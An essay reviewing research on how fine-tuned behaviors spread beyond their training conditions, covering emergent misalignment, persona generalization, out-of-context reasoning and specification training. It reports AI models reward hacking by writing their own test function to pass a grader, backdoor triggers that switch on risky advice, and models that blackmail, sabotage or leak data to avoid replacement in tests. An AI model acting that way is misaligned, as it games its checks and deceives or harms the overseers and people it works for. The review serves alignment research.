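It is odd that a generally misaligned model predicts bad medical advice better than a model misaligned only on medical questions. The reason may be that the narrow model has to recognize which questions are medical, and even rare mistakes can add a lot to the training loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every target token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A narrow model gives 0.95 when it recognizes a medical question but 0.01 on the one question in twenty that it misses. Its average loss is about 0.28, even though it does better on the other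 nineteen. This is only a conjecture, and a capable model should rarely fail to recognize a medical question. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining, so the preference for it may come from concepts the model had before fine-tuning.

Mixing in other data may still work if developers choose it well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares four defenses that a company selling fine-tuning could use, including a KL penalty. Mixing in general instruction examples worked best overall when the examples were selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

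### One push for every prompt

A further reason for losing the condition may lie in what fine-tuning does inside the model. Many of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. A layer of the model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

output = Wx + BAx

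If the input and output have 4,000 numbers each, W has 16 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, with 8,000 entries in total. The added part is then b multiplied by the number a·x. The prompt can change the size and sign of that number, so the added part can move the output forwards or backwards along b, but not in any other direction.

A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers v that researchers add to a hidden state h, regardless of the prompt.

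Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA often learns something close to a steering vector even when it has the capacity to learn more. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B at rank 64 on tasks that test *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws and acts on a conclusion that its training data implies but the current prompt doesn't contain. In one task, the model learns to pick the risky option in many scenarios that never label the options as risky or safe, and is then asked about its own attitude to risk. The researchers compared the vectors that a single-layer LoRA adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line.

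They then trained steering vectors without any LoRA. These did at least as well as LoRA on the tasks where LoRA had worked. A vector extracted from a model trained to play safe was most similar to the model's internal representations of words like "cautious" and "lowering", which suggests that training had pushed the model toward a general concept. In the tasks about code-named cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so they supplied a condition themselves. The risk task is better evidence of a constant push, because there they added the vector at the end of every prompt.

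*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is also consistent with this view. An automated investigator could identify the subject of a model's narrow fine-tuning from the differences between the model's hidden states and those of an earlier version. This worked even when the earlier version was the raw pretrained model, so the differences also included all the effects of ordinary chat training.

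A constant push can still produce behavior that depends on the prompt, for example when the model already responded differently to different prompts before fine-tuning. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving bad advice, ln(p / (1 − p)), start at −1 for medical questions and −6 for cooking questions, and fine-tuning adds 4 to both. The chance of bad advice rises from 27 to 95 percent for medicine but only from 0.2 to 12 percent for cooking. The model seems to have learned a condition about medicine, even though fine-tuning added the same amount to the log-odds for both topics.

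Another way is through *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The better a query q matches a key k, measured by q·k, the more information the model copies from that earlier token. If a constant push changes the query by δ, the match becomes

(q + δ)·k = q·k + δ·k.

The extra term δ·k is large only for tokens whose keys line up with δ. If a trigger phrase contains one of those tokens, the term makes the model attend more to it when the phrase is present and has little effect when the phrase is absent.

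Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this in a *backdoor* task, where the model had to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. When they replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's across all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. The models failed the out-of-context part of the task, which was to report that they had a backdoor.

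### How the goblins spread

The best-known case of a commercial model showing a behavior outside the condition it was trained for is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", mentioned earlier as a difficulty for the view that models follow incidental cues. OpenAI first measured the overuse after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. "Goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy personality.

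The company then compared reinforcement learning answers to the same task, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. The formula from Soubki and colleagues covers such unintended effects, but the trait must already be present. They note that in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that no answer had could not increase.

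The formula accounts for the extra goblins under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes the matching proportional increase without that prompt to transfer from the Nerdy training, and describes a feedback loop that could spread such habits further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
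4. Developers use some of those answers as supervised training data.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the habit.

The fourth step works like prompt distillation if an answer written under the Nerdy prompt enters the supervised data without that prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened, but it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

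OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool. The account shows convincingly that the habit spread, but not how much of the spread came directly through weights that the Nerdy personality shares with the rest of ChatGPT and how much came through recycled answers.

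### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some behaviors stay with the prompt that accompanied them in training, while others spread to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain the difference in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior in every context, and local personas, which particular prompts bring out. If a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes what the two share, and the behavior spreads. If it brings out a more distant persona, the behavior is more likely to stay with that prompt.

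They motivate the idea with a small experiment in which they trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests weakened this new default but did not remove it, since the model still accepted 26 percent of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

The main test measures how far a behavior spreads. Let B(s′; s) be the rate at which a model trained under system prompt s shows the behavior when tested under system prompt s′. The *narrowness* of training under s is

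Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over the other prompts s′,

leaving out test prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. For example, a Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others, so its narrowness was 17 points. A low score means that the behavior spread only if the model learned it well in the first place.

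Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors, each under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and *reward hacking*, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The characters in the prompts ranged from a secretary to an artificial being born from alchemy, and one prompt was a string of random characters.

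To measure how close a prompt was to the default persona, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts before any fine-tuning, once with that prompt and once with no added system prompt. For each run, they averaged the model's hidden states at the last input token. The distance between the two averages is one minus their cosine similarity, averaged over several middle layers. It is zero if the two point in the same direction.

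Behaviors stayed narrower when the training prompt was farther from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These correlations are substantial for a measurement made before training, but they varied between behaviors. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to compare training prompts, not to predict how far a given behavior will spread. The full list of prompts also includes a few that ask for one of the trained behaviors. These prompts could keep a behavior narrow through the effect used in *inoculation prompting*, rather than through distance. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for an unwanted trait during training so that it generalizes less.

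*Activation patching* gave some idea of where in the model the difference lies. The researchers had used this method before in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), a paper about emergent misalignment. Here they ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its hidden states at certain tokens, one layer at a time, with those of the model before fine-tuning. If the behavior became rarer, it had depended on the replaced states. Behaviors that had spread widely depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. Narrow behaviors depended more on the system prompt's tokens. In the model that learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing a single layer's states at the opening of the assistant's turn lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72 to 46 percent.

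#### Moving a prompt closer to the default

A correlation across prompts could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance and observed the effect. In one experiment, they trained a model on one behavior with no system prompt, then on a second behavior under a persona prompt. Training on goblins first moved the persona prompts closer to the default. It also reduced the narrowness of the second behavior, agreeing with wrong answers, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

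The reductions in narrowness were largest when both stages taught the same behavior, but these figures partly reflect what the first stage had already taught. Narrowness for reward hacking fell from 51.0 to 5.8 points. However, the first stage alone produced reward hacking in 64.5 percent of answers under the other prompts, and the second stage raised this to 71.0 percent, so most of the spread came from the first stage. The goblin result is better evidence. Goblin mentions under other prompts rose from 46.4 percent after the first stage to 68.0 percent after both, while the second stage alone produced 0.4 percent.

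A more direct experiment trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a persona prompt just as it would with no system prompt. For a "playful mentor" prompt, this cut the distance between that prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When the model then learned reward hacking under the prompt, the behavior spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblins, however, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The model still produced goblins mostly under the prompt despite the small distance, so distance evidently explains only part of why a behavior stays tied to a prompt.

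The playful mentor prompt is also the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. So in Zhao and colleagues' small model, a goblin habit learned under Nerdy's first sentence stayed mostly confined to that prompt. OpenAI's finding that the habit spread is compatible with this, partly because the two measures differ. Suppose goblin mentions rise from 1 to 10 percent of answers with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.1 percent without it. OpenAI's comparison would show tenfold growth in both cases, but narrowness would be nearly 10 points. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning and many stages of training, and earlier stages can make the effects of later ones spread further.

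#### Keeping a behavior in its place

If behaviors spread through the default persona, protecting that persona should contain them. Zhao and colleagues use a method they call *persona-preserving regularization*, which adds a KL penalty to keep the model's outputs close to the original model's when there is no system prompt. Soligo and colleagues applied their penalty to the other subjects where they didn't want bad advice, but this one applies only in the context with no system prompt. The question is whether it also keeps the behaviors from spreading to other contexts.

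The penalty largely confined the behavior to the training prompt. With it, the Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 61 percent of answers under that prompt and 4.5 percent under others, compared with 56 and 39 percent without it. The other prompts included personas that the penalty did not cover, which is good evidence that those personas share something with the default.

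The method also made artificial triggers work. The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice, with the sentence "The deployment code is x7k2qm9v" as the system prompt of every example. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 61 percent of the time with the code and 49 percent of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rate under other prompts fell to 4.6 percent and the rate with the code stayed at 61 percent. Putting a cue in every example isn't enough to make the behavior depend on it, because the training data has no examples of what to do when the cue is absent.

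The most practical result comes from reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model could exploit a loophole in the grader by defining its own test function, which earned full marks if it ran without an error. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt that described an expert programmer. Without the penalty, the trained model exploited the loophole in 42 to 55 percent of answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that forbade cheating didn't help. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 percent under every prompt tested, and accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0 to 44.2 percent, close to the 45.4 percent reached without it. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but raised accuracy only to 40.7 percent, though these differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.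 Inoculation prompting left cheating at 23 to 45 percent.

This result is hard to interpret as a test of the theory, because the cheating disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. If the penalty only kept behaviors local, the model should have kept cheating there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model in reinforcement learning must find an exploit by chance before the reward can strengthen it, and that the penalty made this less likely. If so, the method prevented the model from learning to cheat rather than confining the cheating to its context, though prevention is more useful to a developer.

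### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

System prompts are only one kind of condition. In emergent misalignment the lost condition is usually the subject, such as medicine. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, always on one subject, and measured how often they did so on others. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. For a given pair of subjects, most of the resulting models fell near a single line:

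Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, for example, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50 percent of medical questions would do so on about 31 percent of home repair questions. If training continued until the medical rate was 84 percent, the home repair rate would reach about 62 percent.

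A push shared between subjects would produce a line like this. Suppose that the prompts in each subject vary along a bell curve in how close the model already is to giving unsafe advice. Training adds a push of strength c, whose effect is multiplied by g, a number that depends on the subject. The rate on a subject is then Φ(m + gc), where m is that subject's starting point. Eliminating c from the equations for two subjects gives

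Φ⁻¹(p_new) = m_new + (g_new / g_train) × (Φ⁻¹(p_train) − m_train),

which is a straight line with slope g_new / g_train. Other mechanisms could produce a line too, so the fit doesn't establish this one.

For flattery, the line showed nearly equal rates on the training subject and the new subject. A model trained to flatter people who asked about law flattered people who asked about finance or sport about as often, so the learned trigger did not include the subject. Unsafe advice generally spread less. The line also gave useful predictions for models left out of the fit, with a median R² (the share of variation that a prediction explains) of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo 3, which had a slope of only 0.16 when the training subject was extreme sports and the new subject was medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

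The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning don't restore the condition. For one Qwen model, changing the rank of LoRA or the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, altered the slope by at most 0.13. With these settings, a model mostly gave less unsafe advice on new subjects only by learning less on the training subject. Training just three of the model's last layers had a larger effect, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. A developer could use this method to keep more of the behavior on the intended subject. However, the method made no difference to flattery, and the researchers don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice. When they used steering vectors instead of fine-tuning, the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

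### How robust and how general is the change?

Some critics think the discoverers of emergent misalignment overstate how robust it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Answer length therefore explains why the repair seemed so fast and permanent, but it doesn't explain away emergent misalignment, which the researchers reproduced. Earlier work had also reported a sudden internal change that coincided with the change in behavior, but they found none that did so reliably. Their experiments used a single base model and eight test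 questions, so they show that such results can be fragile but not how often they are.

A deeper objection is that the change is less general than a shared character would suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 822 real user prompts. They measured how far each prompt's hidden state was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts, using the model before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so distance would be a less accurate guide to single prompts. Still, the result means that the learned behavior weakens with distance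 from the training data instead of switching on everywhere.

This finding is compatible with a constant push, which can affect different prompts differently, as the example of medicine and cooking showed. Another finding by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single shared change. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for advice datasets. In an OLMo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77. But the medical direction was unrelated to the one learned from insecure code, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent.

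Format also affected how much misalignment the training caused. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Models pick up incidental cues like format from post-training data, so the spread of a character seems to depend partly on such cues.

Li and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned model doesn't simply take on an evil persona. For comparison, they gave the original models a system prompt telling them to be evil. With that prompt, the correlation between distance and maliciousness was close to zero on average across four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the results with the prompt varied widely between models. The correlation was −0.66 for OLMo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. So in OLMo,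 at least, this test doesn't distinguish a fine-tuned model from one playing an evil persona.

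## Third view: models infer the reason behind the examples

On the third view, models can infer the reason behind their training examples and use it in new cases. Similarly, a person who read a few hundred refusals would probably guess the reason for them, and would then know what to do with a harmful request unlike any of those refused.

Inferring a reason can look like a change of character, because both would make a behavior appear in contexts unlike the training prompts. But if a model infers a reason, how far the behavior spreads should depend on what the model already knows about why someone would behave that way. Changing that knowledge should then change the learned trigger, even if the examples stay the same.

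### Early work on out-of-context reasoning

The third view requires out-of-context reasoning, and early research on it used models that are now several generations old. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, always answers in German. The training text contained no answers from Pangolin, and in the test the models had to reply as Pangolin to a prompt that didn't mention German.

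After training on 300 copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task in at most 6 percent of tests. It had scored 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17 percent. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

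A further experiment with a LLaMA model has more to do with triggers. The researchers asked for film reviews in English and used reinforcement learning with the reward

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × German(y),

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the answer y is, and German(y) is 1 if the answer is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions was answering in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps. A model without those descriptions never discovered the larger reward. Afterwards, however, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had helped it find the behavior, but reinforcement learning then weakened the condition attached to it.

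These models received a rule without examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, which is closer to post-training, in *Connecting the Dots*. In their setup, a hidden fact z, which they call a latent state, determines both the training documents and the test:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z)

The process φ_T generates the documents d₁ to dₙ, and the process φ_E generates the test questions Q. The questions look nothing like the documents, so a model can do well on the test only by learning z.

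In one task, z is the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. Each document gives a slightly inaccurate distance from City 50337 to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned on such documents named the right city 56 percent of the time across five hidden cities. Asked about the city's local food, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task with up to 200 training documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. So the fine-tuned models probably learned z during training rather than working it out when they answered.

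A hidden city has a name that the model can attach its conclusion to, but a missing trigger usually doesn't. The task in the study that most resembled inferring a missing trigger gave much weaker results. Each document showed three inputs and outputs for one of two arithmetic functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, without naming either. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly, but it was poor at identifying the two functions in a multiple-choice test, although it did better than the baseline. Evidently, a model can reproduce a pattern well without being able to identify it reliably.

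### Inferring an explanation from behavior

In philosophy, *abduction* means inferring the best explanation for some observations. If the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, though someone may have left a sprinkler on. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could do this with facts from its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots, one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and another, called Axolotl, that uses words beginning with vowels. They showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had answered in German, then asked the assistant its name.

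The model answered "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it had seen no earlier answers. It didn't reliably identify the other two chatbots from their behavior, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. One success out of six is weak evidence for a general ability, though that success was clear.

A second experiment was more like post-training. Over seven rounds, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers with a growing share of words that begin with a vowel. A copy with prior knowledge of Axolotl used such words half the time after four rounds, while a copy without that knowledge took seven. Prior knowledge of a character seems to make its behavior easier to learn. But the model's tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked early and had fallen below its starting level by the sixth round. Imran and colleagues suggest that this could be ordinary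 forgetting, but it is still some evidence against the idea that the model kept up the behavior because it had concluded that it was Axolotl.

### How prior knowledge selects a reason

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how prior knowledge could decide between reasons that fit the same examples. Let R₁ and R₂ be two possible reasons and D the training examples. Then

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

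The first factor on the right compares how well the two reasons predict the examples. If they predict them equally well, the factor equals 1, and no number of examples will change the odds between the reasons.

Suppose a learner sees that someone prefers cream cheese to Brie and makes several similar choices. Before seeing these examples, the learner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the person values affordable things, a 10 percent chance that they value American things, and a 60 percent chance that they have neither value. A person with either value would certainly make these choices, and a person with neither would make them 10 percent of the time. After the examples, the probabilities are about 65 percent for affordability, 22 percent for American things, and 13 percent for neither. The learner is now much more confident that the person has one of these values, but affordability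 is still three times as likely as a liking for American things. This comparison can be useful even if a language model doesn't calculate anything like it.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment, and changed the starting odds. A *model specification* is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss its specification. The experiment had four steps:

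1. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for things associated with America.
2. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the cheese preferences.
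4. They tested the models on subjects that the transcripts didn't include.

The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The one trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Other copies that were trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese transcripts, showed the new preferences less often. That fits the Bayesian account, in which the documents favor one value over the other and the examples make it more likely that the assistant holds either one. The experiment shows that prior knowledge can determine which rule a model learns, but because the documents supplied the reason for these preferences, it doesn't show that a model would have thought of the reason unaided.

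### From cheese to shutdown

Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct by AI agents. In their tests, a model runs a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how a fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model should distrust the idea that its ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations without tools or emails, so the models had to behave well in a setting very different from their training.

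The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model behaved badly. The middle row is a baseline modeled on deliberative alignment, whose examples include written reasoning about the specification.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Specification documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, examples with reasoning had already removed most of the misconduct, and the documents halved the rest.

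The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. When the researchers increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. They warn that the method might therefore add little to large-scale training on reasoning, although the test can't distinguish the two models once both score near zero. One reading is that enough reasoned examples teach the model what the documents would have taught it. In the smaller experiments, Qwen3 needed about ten times as many reasoned examples without the documents to match the result with them.

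### Rules or explained values?

Developers disagree about what a specification should contain. Some favor clear, detailed rules, because more rules cover more situations and a general value may be too vague to restrain a model in an unfamiliar situation. Others favor explaining the values behind the rules, so that the model can work out what to do where no rule applies. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement underlies some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec, which relies more on rules, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which relies more on judgment.

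One experiment compared three specifications built around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third broke each rule into many subrules, using about as much text as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misconduct in the agent tests, so the results don't support replacing detail with explanations.

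Explanations did have an advantage on one failure, which the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. This is a mistake about a trigger, since the model invokes a rule in a case that the rule's purpose excludes. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20 percent with bare rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations of what the rules were for. The corresponding figures for Qwen3 were 6, 2 and 0 percent. These results all come from one kind of scenario, where the right conduct is fairly clear once the model has the right priorities. Detailed rules might do better in cases where people with the same values would still disagree.

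### Reasons in Claude's training

Anthropic has studied the same problem in its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 percent of the time on average.

They first trained it on good conduct in very similar scenarios. About 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers to such scenarios under a system prompt and removed the prompt before training, much as in prompt distillation. The most effective prompt asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about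 3 percent. Results were similar when all the datasets had 8,000 examples.

The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the action alone can't explain the difference. But the second set's answers came from a model given different instructions, and may have differed from the first set's in tone or caution as well as in the reasons they gave. Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that reasons matter more than actions is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

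A more surprising result came from training on the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises them on how to think about it. In each conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, Claude misbehaved in about 1 percent of the tests. Reaching that rate with examples resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. Nearly all of the effect depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the content of the answers rather than from the dilemmas themselves.

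The learned triggers also differed in how broadly they applied. Training on close copies of the tests didn't reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on the advice data did best on an older version of that audit. Anthropic had used such close copies in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The first view would predict this result when all the examples share the features of one scenario. The advice data didn't contain those features, so they can't explain why it worked.

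Some other results fit the second view better. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. But these models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had learned facts about a character without fully applying them to themselves.

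Later experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's assessment is a general judgment rather than an experiment, but it draws on newer models and a wider range of behavior than the three tests of temptation used by Kutasov and colleagues, who had warned that their tests might miss scenarios in which Claude would do harm. Both accounts can be true if training on reasons generalizes better than training on actions but still often generalizes poorly.

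### Do behaviors with a common explanation spread together?

If a model infers an explanation from one behavior, it should also show other behaviors that follow from that explanation, without being trained on them. Two studies from October 2026 tested this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, took their predictions from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. Beck proposed that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try.

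Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model saw about 343 reactions, all written from one of six beliefs about oneself. Three were being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three were their positive opposites. The reactions rarely named the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. The researchers analyzed 60 questions on matters outside the training data, such as what the speaker remembers or why something happened.

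They set out three predictions in advance. A model that had only learned to associate certain wordings would show no consistent change on these questions. If it had learned a gloomy or cheerful tone, all the negative or all the positive beliefs would rise together. If it had learned the belief, that belief would rise more than the others. The results came closest to the third prediction. On average, the models chose the trained belief in 31 to 41 percent of questions, up from 17 percent. Among replies with the right tone, the trained belief made up 46 to 52 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from tone alone. The exception was "unlovable". Training on that belief raised "worthless" even more, and the clinicians who checked the questionnaire also confused these two most often.

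The beliefs affected other tasks too. Models trained on reactions that reflected a belief in being incapable said "I don't know" more often than models trained on reactions that reflected the opposite belief, and about three to six times as often on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Nothing in their training data concerned factual questions or admitting ignorance. Training on a few hundred remarks about late buses can therefore change when a model declines to answer.

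Two other findings make it less likely that the models inferred a belief from the examples. The researchers rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each sentence, then trained models on the easier or the harder half. The harder half produced a smaller change overall, but the change carried over to untrained questions in about the same proportion. The situation also had little effect on the models' replies. When the researchers corrected for how strongly a Llama model favored each reply under a neutral prompt, most of the shift disappeared, and what remained was no longer specific to the trained belief. In Beck's theory, particular situations activate particular beliefs, whereas these models learned to reply as an incapable person would without learning which situations prompt such replies.

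Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created the common explanation themselves. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two behaviors, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced neither behavior to any noticeable extent. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior, such as the duck-like explanations. Across three characters and two models, the second behavior then appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers to suitable questions, but it never appeared in models trained without the documents.

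The effect was also selective. Another character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum computing to conquer humanity. Training on an interest in quantum mechanics led the model to express the wish to conquer, while training on an interest in chemistry or AI did so in at most 10 percent of answers. For a third character, the selectivity may partly reflect the content of the training documents, because the instructions for writing them included the statement that anyone with a different favorite animal would have a different favorite tree.

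One of Quanquer's two behaviors explains the other, since the alien studies quantum computing for the sake of conquest. Ducky's two behaviors still became linked, even though talking like a duck gives no reason to discourage friendships. A model might infer that it is Ducky because it talks like Ducky, and so discourage friendships as Ducky does. That inference would be about identity rather than purpose, much as with Imran and colleagues' chatbots.

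Even this explanation fits another experiment less well. The researchers added documents about a new character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document linked whisky with the duck style. After training on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of answers to suitable questions. A model reasoning carefully would have concluded at most that it was Ducky, who isn't known to recommend whisky. A chain of associations, from the duck style to friendships and from friendships to whisky, explains the result more easily. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

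### Reasons or associations?

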